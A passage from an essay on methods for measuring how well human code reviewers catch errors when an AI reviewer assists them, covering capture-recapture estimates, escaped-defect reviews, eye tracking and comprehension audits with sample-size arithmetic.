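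The estimate can also be too high. If people look for missing content while the AI checks form, the two lists may share only 15 errors, which raises the estimate to 193.

With only two lists, we can't tell the direction of the bias. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of a field that counts disease cases this way, recommends at least three sources for that reason. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for software inspection at four inspectors, far more than most changes get. Estimates for real code can also seldom be checked. Eick and colleagues introduced the method to software inspection by applying it to 13 review sessions, and *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that nobody knew the true number of defects in any of them.

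An escaped-defect review starts from errors that caused harm. For each incident, the team finds the change that caused it and checks whether the AI flagged the problem, whether a person reviewed the change, and whether a careful reader would have noticed the bug. The last question is hard to judge in hindsight, because a bug looks obvious once someone has explained it. A fairer test is to mix the old change with harmless ones and give them to reviewers who don't know the outcome. If most of these reviewers catch the bug, the original reviewer probably wasn't looking closely.

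Such reviews take months to accumulate and include only the errors that surfaced. A team that can't wait could have experienced developers review a random sample of recently approved changes from scratch, without seeing the AI's output. The team could then compare the errors that both the AI and the first reviewer missed with those the first reviewer caught. This takes a lot of expert time and leaves out any errors the experts also miss, but it requires no planted bugs or deception. It may be the best option available to a small company.

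### Watching and questioning reviewers

Eye tracking can help explain why a reviewer missed an error. If their eyes never reached the faulty line, their attention was probably steered elsewhere or they stopped searching early. If they looked at it for several seconds and moved on, they may have lacked the skill to recognise the problem or been thinking about something else. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* planted faults in its code but didn't count how many of them reviewers found, so it couldn't distinguish between these causes. A company could ask a few dozen volunteers from its main experiment to review some changes with an eye tracker running, though they would be less likely to skim if they knew their eyes were being recorded.

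Another option is to ask people what they understood. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, as in an oral exam. Those people get little notice, so they can't cram, and they must explain without an AI's help the design, how the code behaves and how it could fail. The auditors grade their understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and a failure pauses any release that depends on the work.

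A software team could question a reviewer in much the same way the day after an approval. A reviewer who can't say what a change does has not scrutinised it, however long they had it open. But a reviewer can understand a design thoroughly and still overlook an inverted condition, so these audits are a poor substitute for measuring detection. They do cover shared knowledge of the code, one of the benefits of review that planted bugs can't measure.

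If failures are common, a few audits will probably find one. When a quarter of all work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Showing that an AI reviewer has made understanding worse takes more audits, because some work would fail even without the AI reviewer. By the earlier sample-size calculation, a team would need about 100 audits in each group to detect a rise in failures from 10% to 25%.

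Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to take more care if they know they may be audited. That is plausible, although telling airline pilots they would be accountable didn't significantly change their performance. Nobody has tested a comprehension audit yet, so we don't know whether two auditors would give the same reviewer the same grade.
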